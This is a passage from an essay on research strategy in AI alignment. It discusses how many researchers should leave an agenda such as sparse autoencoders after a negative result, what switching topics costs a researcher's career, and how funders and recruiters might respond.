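A negative result rarely justifies moving everyone off an agenda, because each additional researcher usually adds less value than the last. Suppose 100 people are split equally between two agendas, and each doubling of the number of people on an agenda adds the same amount of value, initially equal for both. If a negative result halves that amount for one agenda, the best division becomes 33 people on that agenda and 67 on the other. That means 17 of its 50 people should move, or fewer once ramp-up time is included. The exact numbers depend on the assumption about doubling. Everyone should leave an agenda that has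 been refuted outright, and an agenda that needs a minimum team to make any progress may not be worth continuing with two thirds of its people.

The 17 who leave should be those who lose least by it, such as people with general skills or an existing interest in the other topic. But if the most specialized and committed researchers all remain, they will also decide whether later results justify continuing, so it would help to have someone outside the group judge those results.

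### Who bears the cost

A move that helps the field can still hurt the career of the researcher who makes it. Suppose her career benefits by 0.9 a year if she remains a known interpretability specialist, and by 0.8 a year if she becomes one of many people in adversarial training. Her career would never recover what it lost in the move, even if the move's value for safety would make up for the loss from switching in 1.75 years. She may move anyway, since many people enter alignment research because they care about the outcome, but a field that relies on this will get fewer moves than it needs.

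Governments and universities have the same problem across science. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports on a *Nature* editorial that responded to Hill and colleagues' findings by calling for science to encourage and reward willingness to explore new fields. The argument is sound when others benefit from what explorers find, but it is weaker for a researcher who leaves a disappointing method for whatever is currently most popular, since plenty of people will already be working on that.

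A funder could reduce what a researcher loses by switching topics if it paid her salary for a year without expecting papers. This would probably cost far less than the millions of dollars that Myers estimated for biomedical scientists who were content with their topics. Employers could help by not judging her on her first project after the switch. Some of the organizations that MATS Research interviewed found that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. A capable researcher who has just switched topics could also look slow to them at first.

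Support for a researcher who switches topics should not depend on her agreeing that her old method is no longer worth pursuing. If retraining grants go only to people who publicly give up on autoencoders, she has a financial reason to exaggerate the negative result, just as she previously had a professional reason to play it down.

### Leaving some people in place

When a result is not decisive, keeping a few people on the topic helps in case it proves useful after all. Even Google DeepMind did not ask everyone to leave the topic. If autoencoders later turn out to need only a better training method, somebody has to know enough to notice. A new group would have to build up that knowledge again, possibly when little time remained.

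*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a dissenting essay, gives a reason to separate researchers who stay from those who move. It argues that studying a model's internals takes extra effort, so if researchers must also beat simpler methods that ignore the internals, the projects that survive will be those that improved the measured result, whether or not anyone understood the model better. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric. It has a point about teams that try to do both, because a deadline on a practical task will usually take priority over understanding. But the DeepMind team adopted practical tests after learning little from better reconstruction scores, and without any test, the goal of understanding could justify an agenda indefinitely.

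A reasonable compromise is to let the remaining group choose its own test in advance. The autoencoder researchers might say that within 18 months they expect to find a dangerous model behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, since they claim the method is good for this. If they fail, it will be harder for them to argue that someone chose the wrong task.

How many people should stay depends partly on whether small safety improvements can add up, which no experiment on autoencoders can settle. One commenter on Google DeepMind's statement complained that large parts of the field had stopped trying to solve misalignment and were settling for small reductions in risk. Others replied that most progress comes from such small improvements, and that enough of them could reduce the danger substantially. Someone who thinks only a deep understanding of intelligence will help should assign a very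 low *v*₁ to monitors that need little compute, and would rationally stay with an ambitious agenda after several failures. Someone who expects small improvements to add up would leave much sooner on the same evidence.

### Recruiting different people

The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that the field has gone wrong and that redirecting the people already in it will not be enough to fix it. It claims that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because solving them would prevent a catastrophe. It gives the example of two newcomers. Alice spends several months on a hard problem, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical policy work. Bob picks an easier topic, gets modest results, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on Bob's kind of problem, even though nobody has judged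 it more important.

Telling every researcher to move after a negative result would gradually empty the hardest agendas first, because failures are more common on hard problems. A low chance of success has to count against an agenda, but so does a low value if it succeeds. Funders can see a low chance of success much more easily than a low value.

The essay proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral researcher in physics. It attributes the present situation largely to recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its author has tried training people instead and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. In the author's experience, physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see ways to start on them that other people don't.

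No study has tested this claim, and the general evidence gives some reason to doubt it. A physicist entering alignment would be making a larger pivot than an interpretability researcher who takes up adversarial training, so she would probably lose more at first. But alignment is a young field, so she would have less to catch up on than she would in biology. If the hard problems really are beyond most current researchers, a slow start also matters less than whether the person can eventually make progress on them.

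Organizations have tried to attract established scientists from other fields, with unclear results. Some people involved doubt that good judgement about research problems carries over between fields. Funding may be less of an obstacle than the essay suggests. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, counted about $40 million in grants over roughly a year for mathematical research aimed at stronger safety guarantees.

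The essay also recommends that the recruits form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that the field's habits do not draw them towards easier problems. But this would also cut them off from people who could tell them which ideas have already failed.
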